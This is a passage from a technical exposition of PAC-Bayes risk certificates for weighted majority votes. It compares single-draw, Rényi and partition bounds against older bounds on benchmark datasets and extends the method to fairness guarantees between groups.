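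Because Markov's inequality here covers one sample and one draw together, the user has less freedom than with the original theorem:

- The original theorem holds for all posteriors at once. This one holds only for the posterior of a learning procedure fixed in advance. An analyst who tries five learning rates and keeps the best result must divide δ by five, which adds ln 5 ≈ 1.6 to the numerator.
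- The guarantee covers the first draw. Drawing ten vectors and keeping the best one adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3.
- The guarantee does not cover the vote with the average weights, or any other vector that the user picks on purpose.

These penalties are small when the sample is large. In the running example, the prior gave each of the 74 voters a parameter of 0.1, and the posterior raised ten of these parameters to 20. The log density ratio then has a mean of 44.7 and a standard deviation of 3.3 across draws, and it never exceeds 55.5. The drawn votes err on 5.1% of the sample on average. A vote with that error rate has a risk of at most about 0.077 for a typical draw and 0.080 for the least favourable one. The margin bound of Biggs and colleagues gave 0.082 for a fixed vote.

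### A penalty that does not depend on the draw

The theorem from 2024 replaces the log density ratio with the Rényi divergence between the whole posterior and the whole prior. For any λ > 1 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

kl(R̂(MV_θ)‖R(MV_θ)) ≤ {[(2λ − 1)/(λ − 1)] ln(2/δ) + D_λ(Q_S‖P) + ln(2√n)}/n

This proof uses Markov's inequality twice, each time with failure probability δ/2. The first use limits how far a function of the drawn vector can exceed its average over Q_S. Hölder's inequality then bounds that average by a factor containing the Rényi divergence, multiplied by an average over the prior, which the second use of Markov's inequality bounds. Together, the two uses produce the large coefficient on ln(2/δ).

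For λ = 1.5, which Bastian and colleagues used in their experiments, and δ = 0.05, the first term is 14.8, compared with ln(1/δ) = 3.0 in the other bound. A larger λ lowers this term towards 7.4 but raises the divergence. In the running example, the Rényi divergence is 46.7, and the limit on the drawn vote's risk is 0.080 instead of 0.077. With only 245 examples, the difference between 14.8 and 3.0 alone would add 0.048 to the right-hand side.

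In return, the penalty is the same for every draw, which makes it easier to minimise. With Dirichlet distributions, the divergence is finite only if each voter's posterior parameter is more than (λ − 1)/λ times its prior parameter. For λ = 1.5, the posterior parameter must be more than a third of the prior parameter.

### Training a vote to keep

The learning algorithm resembles the Monte Carlo version of the stochastic majority vote, except that it draws one weight vector per step instead of ten and minimises one of the two new bounds. After training, it draws a final weight vector θ, returns the majority vote with those weights, and computes the certificate from that vote's actual error rate on the whole training set.

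Bastian and colleagues tested both penalties on nine datasets with two labels, using decision stumps fixed in advance as voters, and on six datasets with more labels, using random forests trained on halves of the data. The table gives the bound and then the test error, averaged over ten runs. The second column shows whichever of the factor-two, tandem and binomial methods had the lowest bound.

| Dataset | Best of the three older bounds | Stochastic vote, exact | One draw, log density ratio | One draw, Rényi |
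|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 0.757 / 0.255 | 0.422 / 0.267 | 0.515 / 0.268 | 0.548 / 0.286 |
| Adult | 0.410 / 0.162 | 0.248 / 0.223 | 0.268 / 0.241 | 0.273 / 0.241 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.362 / 0.124 | 0.159 / 0.128 | 0.182 / 0.147 | 0.202 / 0.169 |
| Mushroom | 0.114 / 0.011 | 0.047 / 0.013 | 0.060 / 0.019 | 0.066 / 0.020 |
| Splice | 0.464 / 0.071 | 0.321 / 0.144 | 0.293 / 0.101 | 0.317 / 0.106 |
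| Pendigits | 0.090 / 0.032 | 0.048 / 0.034 | 0.051 / 0.034 | 0.060 / 0.034 |
| MNIST | 0.308 / 0.145 | 0.159 / 0.149 | 0.160 / 0.148 | 0.166 / 0.148 |
| Protein | above 1 / 0.544 | 0.590 / 0.548 | 0.592 / 0.554 | 0.603 / 0.550 |

Both penalties gave much lower bounds than the older methods on all 15 datasets. All three older bounds were vacuous on Protein, and the tandem bound was also vacuous on Haberman and tic-tac-toe. Fixing the draw raised the bound only slightly on large datasets. On the six datasets with more labels, the log-ratio bound was within 0.3 percentage points of the stochastic vote's bound. The largest gap was 9.3 points on Haberman, which has 306 examples. The stochastic vote had the higher bound only on Splice, where its results varied widely between runs.

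Bastian and colleagues describe the test errors as comparable, and most of them are. However, minimising the factor-two bound gave a test error of 22.4% on MNIST, against 14% to 15% for every other method. On Adult, both penalties produced a vote with a test error of 24.07% in every run, the same as the Monte Carlo stochastic vote, while the binomial method had 16.2%.

The Rényi version trained faster than both versions of the stochastic vote on every dataset. On Adult it took 438 seconds, compared with 1,159 for the Monte Carlo version and 1,795 for the exact one. The log-ratio version was the slowest of the four on Mushroom, Phishing and Splice, because its penalty changes with every draw, which makes the optimisation less stable.

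### What the certificate covers when the data are split

For the forests, Bastian and colleagues used cross-bounding, in which each half of the data certifies a vote over trees grown on the other half. They draw one weight vector for each forest, so there are two fixed votes, MV₁ and MV₂. With equal halves, the theorem limits the average of their risks:

kl(average empirical risk‖average true risk) ≤ [r₁ + r₂ + ln(8n/δ²)]/n

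Here r₁ and r₂ are the log density ratios of the two draws. On MNIST, the certified 0.160 bounds the average risk of two separate votes. A classifier that flipped a coin to choose between them for each prediction would have a risk equal to this average, but it would be random. The certificate does not cover a single vote over both forests, and one of the two votes could have up to twice the certified risk.

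The proof first bounds the risk of each vote separately, from its own half of the data, and both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. A user who needs one classifier can therefore compute both bounds and deploy the vote with the lower one. The combined bound is the average of the two separate bounds, so the bound for one vote alone is about as tight. However, that vote's trees have learned from only half of the data.

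### An exact relation between fixed and random

Leblanc and Germain start from a fixed vote instead of a random draw. Let R(Q) be the average risk of any randomised classifier, such as the Gibbs classifier or a stochastic majority vote. Let o be its risk on the examples that the fixed vote gets right, and let i be its risk on the examples that the fixed vote gets wrong. The fixed vote errs with probability R(MV), so

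R(Q) = i × R(MV) + o × [1 − R(MV)]

Solving for the vote's risk gives

R(MV) = [R(Q) − o]/(i − o)

This equality holds for any fixed classifier as long as i and o differ. In the running example, the Gibbs classifier has a risk of 0.7 on the 5% of examples that the vote gets wrong and 0.14/0.95 = 0.147 on the other 95%. The formula gives (0.175 − 0.147)/(0.7 − 0.147) = 0.05, the vote's true risk.

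When i and o are unknown, lower limits on both give an upper limit on the vote's risk. For the Gibbs classifier, o is at least 0, and i is at least 1/2 because the wrong voters hold at least half the weight whenever the vote errs. Inserting these two values gives the factor-two bound. The table shows how much each value loosens the bound in the running example, ignoring sampling error.

| Information about o and i | Limit on the vote's risk |
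|---|---|
| o ≥ 0 and i ≥ 1/2 | 0.35 |
| o ≥ 0 and i = 0.7 | 0.25 |
| o = 0.147 and i ≥ 1/2 | 0.078 |
| o = 0.147 and i = 0.7 | 0.05 |

Most of the loss comes from setting o to zero, which ignores all the errors that individual voters make on examples the vote gets right.

Leblanc and Germain prove a version of the PAC-Bayes theorem that uses estimates of o and i from the sample, but it requires a vote fixed before anyone sees the data. If the running example's vote were fixed beforehand, this theorem would give a limit of about 0.135. The vote's own error rate on the same 10,000 examples would give a limit of 0.0555, so the estimates do not help bound the error rate in that case. For a vote with learned weights, Leblanc and Germain need limits on o and i that hold for every vote and every distribution of the data. For the Gibbs classifier, the only such limit on o is zero, but the limit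 on i can be better than 1/2.

### The partition bound

When the vote errs, the wrong voters form a group that holds at least half of the weight. Let w* be the smallest total weight, at or above 1/2, that any group of voters can have. Then i is at least w*, and

R(MV_ρ) ≤ R(ρ)/w*

Finding w* means solving the partition problem, which is to split a list of numbers into two groups with sums as equal as possible. The larger sum is w*. The problem is hard in the worst case, but Leblanc and Germain solved it in about an eighth of a second or less on average for each of their datasets, with up to 1,250 voters.

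Suppose N voters have equal weight. If N is odd, at least (N + 1)/2 of them must be wrong for the vote to err, so w* = (N + 1)/(2N) and the factor in front of the Gibbs risk is 2N/(N + 1). This factor is 1.5 for three voters and 1.98 for 101. If N is even, the voters can split evenly and the factor stays at 2. The bound therefore does not improve for the ten voters of the running example, while nine equal voters would get a factor of 1.8. Unequal weights rarely help when there are many voters, because at least one group of voters will usually have almost exactly half the weight. Twenty voters, for example, form more than a million groups.

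With Dirichlet weights, i is at least the chance that a random vote errs on an example where the voters that err hold the share w* of the parameters. That chance can be far above 1/2. The next table shows the resulting factor when the parameters are equal and sum to 200.

| Voters | Factor, drawing single voters | Factor, Dirichlet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 1.83 | 1.11 |
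| 101 | 1.98 | 1.80 |

Leblanc and Germain also cover Gaussian weights. With these, even a unanimous ensemble sometimes errs after a random draw, so o has a positive lower bound for problems with two labels.

### Clipping and rescaling the weights

The value of w* jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent cannot minimise the partition bound directly. Leblanc and Germain first minimise the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on R(Q). Then they apply three adjustments, repeating each for as long as it lowers the partition bound:

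- Clipping sets the smallest weights to zero.
- A coordinate search raises the largest weights and lowers the smallest.
- Rescaling multiplies all the parameters by a common factor. For Dirichlet and Gaussian weights, larger parameters make the random votes agree more often with the fixed one, which raises i but also changes the divergence.

The guarantee remains valid after these changes, because the bound on R(Q) holds for all posteriors at once.

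Clipping can help, for example, when a vote has weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first voter decides every prediction, and w* is 0.6, so the factor is 1.67. Setting the two small weights to zero changes no prediction but raises w* to 1, so the bound becomes the PAC-Bayes bound on the risk of the first voter alone, with no extra factor.

### The tightest certificates and the votes behind them

Leblanc and Germain compared their bound with others on 12 datasets, using decision stumps for datasets with two labels and forests of 200 trees for those with more. Each method could use any distribution over weights that its theory allows, and they reported results for the distribution that gave the lowest bound. The table shows the bound and the test error for ten of the datasets.

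| Dataset | Factor-two bound | Tandem bound | Partition bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 0.752 / 0.265 | above 1 / 0.261 | 0.378 / 0.265 |
| Adult | 0.469 / 0.222 | 0.529 / 0.158 | 0.232 / 0.217 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.402 / 0.120 | 0.474 / 0.117 | 0.247 / 0.236 |
| Mushroom | 0.122 / 0.048 | 0.206 / 0.005 | 0.061 / 0.048 |
| Phishing | 0.258 / 0.111 | 0.336 / 0.064 | 0.249 / 0.111 |
| Pendigits | 0.120 / 0.025 | 0.171 / 0.015 | 0.089 / 0.014 |
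| Sensorless | 0.168 / 0.041 | 0.212 / 0.039 | 0.014 / 0.004 |
| MNIST | 0.269 / 0.080 | 0.447 / 0.044 | 0.236 / 0.226 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.407 / 0.171 | 0.586 / 0.130 | 0.266 / 0.254 |
| Protein | 0.849 / 0.349 | above 1 / 0.366 | 0.558 / 0.538 |

The partition bound was the lowest on all 12 datasets. The comparison also included an older type of bound based on the VC dimension, which for a weighted vote equals the number of voters. This bound was usually very loose, but it was lower than the tandem bound on four datasets.

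The tandem bound was looser than the factor-two bound on every dataset, although it uses more information about the voters. On MNIST, the tandem bound was 44.7% and the factor-two bound 26.9%. This is partly because the two bounds apply to different randomised classifiers. The factor-two figure comes from drawing Gaussian weight vectors, and the tandem figure from drawing single trees. When Bastian and colleagues used single trees for both, the factor-two bound was 47.2% and the tandem bound 44.8%.

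The classifier with the lowest bound often performed poorly. On MNIST, the vote with the partition bound of 23.6% had a test error of 22.6%, while the vote using the weights from the tandem bound had a test error of 4.4%. Choosing the classifier with the lowest bound would therefore have led to about five times as many errors.

These votes appear to depend almost entirely on one voter. With single-voter draws, the partition factor lies between 1 and 2, reaching 1 only if one voter has all the weight. On Haberman, Mushroom and a third dataset with stumps, the partition bound is half or nearly half the factor-two bound, so the factor must be close to 1. The same holds on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Cod-RNA when the factor-two bounds come from the single-voter experiments of Bastian and colleagues. The test errors are also consistent with this, since weights that minimise the factor-two bound gave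 22.4% on MNIST in those experiments, close to the 22.6% of the partition method.

The votes' lower accuracy more likely comes from the training step than from the clipping that follows it. When Leblanc and Germain applied the adjustments one at a time, the bound fell but the test error hardly changed. Minimising the Gibbs bound during training, however, concentrates the weight on a few voters, as earlier experiments with forests had shown. If one voter already has more than half the weight, clipping the others removes the factor of two without changing the predictions. This explanation is inferred from the reported bounds and errors, since a direct check would require the final weights.

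The results for Dirichlet weights support the same conclusion, because these weights kept the ensemble intact on MNIST. The test error there was 4.3%, and the partition bound was 31.3%, about twice the stochastic vote's bound in the experiments of Bastian and colleagues. On Pendigits and Sensorless, Dirichlet weights gave both the lower bound and the lower test error.

Twelve datasets appear in both sets of experiments, which allows a rough comparison. The log-ratio bound for one draw was lower than the partition bound on eight of them, including Cod-RNA (0.182 against 0.247) and MNIST (0.160 against 0.236). The partition bound was lower on Haberman, Adult, Protein and Svmguide.

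Test errors on datasets with more than two labels are harder to compare between the two papers. The tandem bounds on MNIST are almost equal, at 0.447 and 0.448, but the test errors are 4.4% and 14.3%. Bastian and colleagues probably counted errors in the stricter way that seems to have inflated the 2021 figures.

### Guarantees about fairness

One way to certify that a majority vote treats two groups of people, a and b, alike is to bound |R_a − R_b|, the absolute difference between its risks on the two groups. This requires an upper limit on one group's risk and a lower limit on the other's, but the factor-two bound and its relatives supply only upper limits.

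The exact relation between fixed and random classifiers works in both directions, and Leblanc and Germain had suggested fairness as an application. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, carried this out for problems with two labels. When the vote is right, the wrong voters hold at most 1 − w* of the weight, so o is at most 1 − w*, and i is at most 1. With single-voter draws this gives

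R(MV_ρ) ≥ [R(ρ) − (1 − w*)]/w*

The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem gives an upper and a lower bound on the Gibbs risk within each of the two groups. Each of these four bounds fails with probability at most δ/4, so with probability at least 1 − δ they together bound the difference in Gibbs risk between the groups for all weightings at once. Each group's bounds depend only on that group's examples, so the guarantee is looser when either group is small.

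The same method covers several standard definitions of fairness, depending on the choice of loss and examples. Demographic parity compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction, whatever the true label. Equalised odds makes this comparison separately for each true label, and equal opportunity makes it only for people whose true label is favourable.

A fairness guarantee for the Gibbs classifier alone could be misleading. Bastian and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted voters, one always wrong on group a and always right on group b, and the other the reverse. Each voter is as unfair as possible, but the Gibbs classifier looks perfectly fair because its risk is 1/2 on both groups.

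The bounds for the fixed vote can nevertheless be very wide. Suppose three voters have equal weight, so that w* is 2/3, and their average risk is 0.3 on group a and 0.4 on group b. Even without sampling error, the bounds on the vote's risk are 0 and 0.45 on group a and 0.1 and 0.6 on group b. The certified difference is then 0.6, although the average voter's risks differ by only 0.1. With many voters, w* is usually close to 1/2, and the lower limit is zero or less unless the Gibbs risk exceeds 1/2. The Gibbs risk can exceed 1/2 with demographic parity, where risk means the rate of unfavourable predictions. If the average voter gives a group unfavourable predictions 80% of the time, the vote does so at least 60% of the time.

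Bastian and colleagues train a fair vote by minimising a weighted sum of two bounds, one on the overall risk and one on the difference between the groups. As with the partition bound, they first optimise the bounds for the randomised classifier by gradient descent. They then clip, shift and rescale the weights to tighten the bounds for the fixed vote. With single-voter draws, the limits on each group's risk become tight only as w* approaches 1, so these adjustments again favour a vote that one voter decides.
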